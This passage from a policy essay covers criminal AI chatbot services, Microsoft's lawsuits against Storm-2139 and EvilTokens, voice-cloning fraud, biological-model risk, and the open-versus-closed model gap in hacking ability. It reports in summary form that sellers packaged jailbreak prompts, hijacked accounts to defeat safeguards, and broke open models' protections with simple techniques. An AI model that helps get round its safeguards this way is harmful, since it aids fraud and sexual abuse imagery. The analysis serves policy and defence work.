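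According to Information Security Buzz, WormGPT shut down after Krebs published his article. The article closed the service faster than most lawsuits have closed nudify sites, perhaps because the programmer had told Krebs he wanted to return to legitimate security work.

Other sellers soon began using the name. In October 2024 one of them launched a new "WormGPT" Telegram bot, which had about 7,500 subscribers. TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum* describes later versions as existing models accessed through Telegram chat. One used xAI's Grok and another used Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral.

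A wider study found the same kind of packaging. *Malla* (2024) collected 25 listings for criminal chatbots from nine underground markets and forums between April and October 2023. The researchers obtained the source code of some services and used it to identify the models behind four of them. In three cases the code contained a *jailbreak*, a prompt written to get around a model's restrictions. FraudGPT, one of the better-known products, cost €90 a month. Ticong (2026) reported in *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* that sellers were still entering the market three years later.

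Awkward payment methods that deter casual nudify customers probably have less effect on these buyers, because fraudsters expect to earn back far more than they spend. *FBI dismantles Chinese phishing service that coached buyers to generate scam sites* (James, 2026) describes an $88 phishing kit that the FBI linked to $1.9 billion in losses. App stores and search engines also matter less, because the sellers advertise on criminal forums. The more useful intermediaries are the hosts, Telegram, and any AI company whose closed model the seller has repackaged.

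### Storm-2139 and EvilTokens

Microsoft has sued the people behind two such services. It calls the first group Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members used customers' exposed login details to get into accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's. They altered what the services would do and resold access. Buyers used it to make sexual images, including fake ones of celebrities. The group had therefore built tools to defeat a closed model's safeguards rather than building its own model.

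In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, which let it seize a website the group depended on. After the court papers became public in January, the group's members speculated about who the defendants were and posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. Some apparently emailed those lawyers to blame each other. By late February Microsoft had named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations.

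Microsoft probably made quick progress partly because it had its own records of the misused accounts, which a city or a victim would not have. But all four people it named were outside the United States, and San Francisco had trouble getting foreign nudify operators to answer its lawsuit.

The second case, EvilTokens, led to arrests. Its operators launched it in February 2026 and sold it through Telegram for $1,500 to join and $500 a month. It helped criminals break into email accounts, then used AI to search the messages for people who could approve payments. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*, reports that Microsoft linked it to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes. Its operators built it largely with AI-written code, and it used several companies' models.

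Microsoft reported EvilTokens to London's Metropolitan Police in August and sued in an American court the next month. It worked with dozens of companies, including Cloudflare and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, to seize 50 websites and disable 150 other web addresses. In September police arrested two men, aged 32 and 38, on suspicion of money laundering and of making articles for use in fraud. Britain's ban on nudify tools is modelled on that fraud offence, so the arrests are mildly encouraging for its supporters. Both men were released on bail, and an arrest does not show that a prosecution will succeed. The case also shows what police can do with a well-prepared complaint, but it is weaker evidence of what they will do for most victims of fake nudes.

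Microsoft (2026) argues that repeated takedowns can change the whole criminal market, because criminals combine several services and the loss of one disrupts the others. That is plausible, but Microsoft is assessing its own campaign. EvilTokens opened a month after Microsoft disrupted RedVDS, a service that rented cheap virtual computers to criminals, so the campaign evidently had not deterred newcomers.

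### Voice-cloning scams

A person who clones a voice to commit fraud may use the software himself and sell nothing, but he still needs a way to reach the victim and somewhere to receive the money. Technology Record's *Microsoft moves against global cybercrime service linked to millions in fraud losses* reports that Microsoft saw criminals combine RedVDS computers with voice cloning and face-swapping to impersonate people. One Alabama drug company lost more than $7.3 million to fraud that involved RedVDS, though it is unclear from the report how much of this depended on a cloned voice.

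The sums can be much larger. SecurityWeek's *3 Charged in Scheme to Use AI to Impersonate CEOs and Attorneys* (2026) reports the indictment of three people accused of stealing about $129 million, often by targeting companies' accounting departments.

Banning voice-cloning software would be difficult because people also use it for dubbing and to speak after losing their own voices. When a scammer imitates an executive to get a company to send money, the company's bank is in a better position to help. It can delay an unusual transfer, and the company can require staff to call the executive back on a number they already have. Both steps work whether the caller used AI or was a good mimic. A host can also interrupt the scammer by closing his rented server, but he has no customers who might leave while he looks for another one.

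### Adapted biological models

Biological models have the least in common with nudify services. They include specialised models, such as the protein-design model ESM3, and general chatbots that can answer questions about laboratory work. Someone who adapts one for their own use needs no advertising, payment system or public website, so measures against sellers wouldn't affect them. Unlike with nudify tools, we have no enforcement record from which to judge what would work instead.

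However, a model cannot make a weapon by itself. The person would also need skill, equipment and materials, possibly including DNA made to order. Companies that make DNA are therefore the nearest equivalent to a payment firm or a host. They can *screen* orders by comparing each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is.

As in the nudify market, a customer whom one company turns away can try another, so screening works well only if nearly every supplier does it. AI may also make dangerous orders harder to recognise, if a model can design a sequence that works like a listed one but looks different. Screening companies would then have to keep improving their software, as antivirus companies do.

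Developers of general models also have some influence. For example, filtering training data has looked more promising for biological knowledge than for nudity. Developers' current safeguards vary. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models in its comparison, though this does not show that the answers would help anyone make a weapon.

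### When one success is a disaster

Closing most suppliers prevents a lot of harm when each one does a limited amount. If 100 nudify services each make 1,000 pictures a month and police close 90 of them, 90,000 fewer pictures will be made each month, provided the customers do not move to the other ten. Fraud is similar. The $88 phishing kit did enormous damage through 3.87 million stolen cards, and each theft prevented leaves one person better off.

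Stopping only some attempts is worth less if a single one could kill a very large number of people. Suppose 100 people each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing such a disaster. The chance that all 100 fail is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 per cent, so the chance of at least one disaster is 99.4 per cent. If the authorities stop 90 of the 100, the chance that the other ten all fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, which still leaves about a 40 per cent chance of disaster.

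The benefit of stopping 90 people depends heavily on each person's chance of success.

| Each person's chance | Risk with 100 people | Risk with 10 people | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | 40% | 60% |
| 1% | 63% | 9.6% | 85% |
| 0.05% | 4.9% | 0.5% | 90% |

When each person's chance of success is very small, stopping nine-tenths of the people removes about nine-tenths of the risk, just as it does with fake nudes. The 5 per cent example is therefore a better argument for acting early than for giving up on partial measures. The same enforcement removes a larger share of the risk if it starts before the technology makes success likely. Even the 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe in the last row may be unacceptable, since most governments would not tolerate that risk if they could reduce it.

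These figures assume that the 100 attempts are *independent*, meaning that one person's success doesn't make the others' any more or less likely. That is unlikely if they all use the same model. In an extreme case, there might be a 5 per cent chance that the model is good enough for everyone to succeed and a 95 per cent chance that everyone fails. The risk is then 5 per cent whether 100 people try or ten. Stopping 90 of them would not reduce it, but keeping the model away from all of them would remove it.

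The calculation also assumes everyone is equally capable. Police are more likely to find people who advertise or make mistakes. Suppose 90 of the 100 have a 1 per cent chance each and the other ten have a 41 per cent chance each, which gives the same average. If police catch all of the 90 but none of the ten, the risk falls from 99.8 to 99.5 per cent. With nudify tools, by contrast, the sellers who advertise most openly probably do much of the harm, so catching them is worthwhile.

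### How far open models trail closed ones

The most capable models usually appear first on their developers' servers, but comparable open-weight models follow within months. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated this delay for hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). It gave two open models 70 short tasks and several simulated networks to attack. One network requires a chain of 32 steps that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

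GLM-5.2 performed about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. The networks also lacked active defenders, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

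Other estimates are similar, though they vary by test. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) looked at GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. For general ability, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average gap of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests may be the fairer measure, because developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen.

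The gap has remained fairly stable since the summer, but both open and closed models have improved. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that, on three new networks, an open model whose weights came out in November matched a closed model from June. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

A person who uses only a home computer has to wait longer. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would take up 160 gigabytes, nearly seven times the memory of a high-end gaming card. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer card catch up with the frontier within a year. Someone who doesn't want to wait can rent a server to run the larger model, but the rental company will then have a record of him.

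### What defenders did with five months

The delay is useful only if somebody uses it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and build working attacks on its own. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. By September the Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, a model with similar abilities that anyone could download.

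Finding a flaw protects users only once they install the repair. Many software projects publish a repair in their code before they send it to users as an update, and the repair can reveal where the flaw is. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM-5.3 to turn such repairs to the Firefox web browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Anthropic had a similar result with Mythos Preview, which built attacks from eight of 18 recent Firefox repairs.

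Defenders therefore have months to find flaws before an open model can find them too, but once they publish a repair, they may have only days to get it installed. Installing it that quickly is easier for a browser that updates itself than for a hospital whose equipment needs testing before every change.

### The argument for controlling weights

Supporters of stricter control stress that nobody can recall an open model or keep its safeguards in place. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of recent open models.

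Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI told The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Saxe warns in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals who run an open model themselves can use it throughout an attack without any company watching. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is somewhat more moderate. He says open models "potentially present a higher risk" but wants safety tests for all powerful models, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

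This argument is stronger for hacking than for nudify tools. The best hacking models are very large and come from a few companies, so rules for laboratories, including compute thresholds, could plausibly cover them. A successful rule would also protect against all later users of a model at once, which matters when their chances of success all depend on that model.

Controlling the release of weights is difficult mainly because the leading open models come from China. The White House's framework for testing frontier models reportedly does not cover open-source ones, and an American rule could not stop a Chinese company from posting weights online. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work. That suggests some willingness to be careful, but two weeks adds little to a gap of several months.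 Controlling weights also does nothing to stop people from selling stolen access to closed models, as Storm-2139 did.

### The argument for resilience

Others conclude that dangerous abilities will spread whatever governments do, so society should invest in *resilience*, which means making attacks less likely to succeed and helping people recover from those that do. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes how organisations could use AI to find and repair flaws in the software they run, without waiting for the company that sold it.

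Supporters of open models add that defenders need them too. Z.ai argues, according to Baptista and Chen, that small security teams and volunteer programmers should have advanced tools, not just the organisations a closed laboratory selects. Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, says that a system which stops one attack can fend off millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, but it also has a commercial interest in open models.

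Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, argued in autumn 2026 that even an accidental release of Mythos in April would have left the world "more or less fine". More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, he saw little public evidence of great harm. After a wave of serious flaws in widely used software, he admitted in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) that he was nervous. He still largely stood by his view, because an attacker needs more than an exploitable flaw. In the Firefox example, the attacker would also have to get people to visit their website.

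Lambert's evidence is a reason to doubt the most alarming predictions about hacking, but it covers only about two months, and attacks can take longer than that to be discovered. We can also learn little from it about biology, where we would expect a long period without a disaster even if the risk were serious.

Unlike enforcement, resilience works against people nobody has identified. In the earlier example, suppose better defences cut each person's chance of success from 5 to 0.5 per cent. With all 100 still active, the risk falls to 39 per cent, about the same as after stopping 90 of them. Doing both reduces it to about 5 per cent. Governments therefore have good reason to combine the two approaches when the possible harm is catastrophic, and they should direct extra spending to whichever approach reduces the remaining risk at a lower cost.

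Resilience can do more against some harms than others. A company can repair software, a bank can return stolen money, and DNA suppliers can refuse an order, but nobody can repair a photograph so that a nudify tool stops working on it. For fake nudes, resilience mostly means helping victims afterward by searching for copies, sending removal requests, and assisting with lost work or legal costs. That would have helped the woman who found her images only after seven months, but it would not have stopped anyone from making them. Governments therefore have more reason to act against the supply of tools for this kind of abuse.
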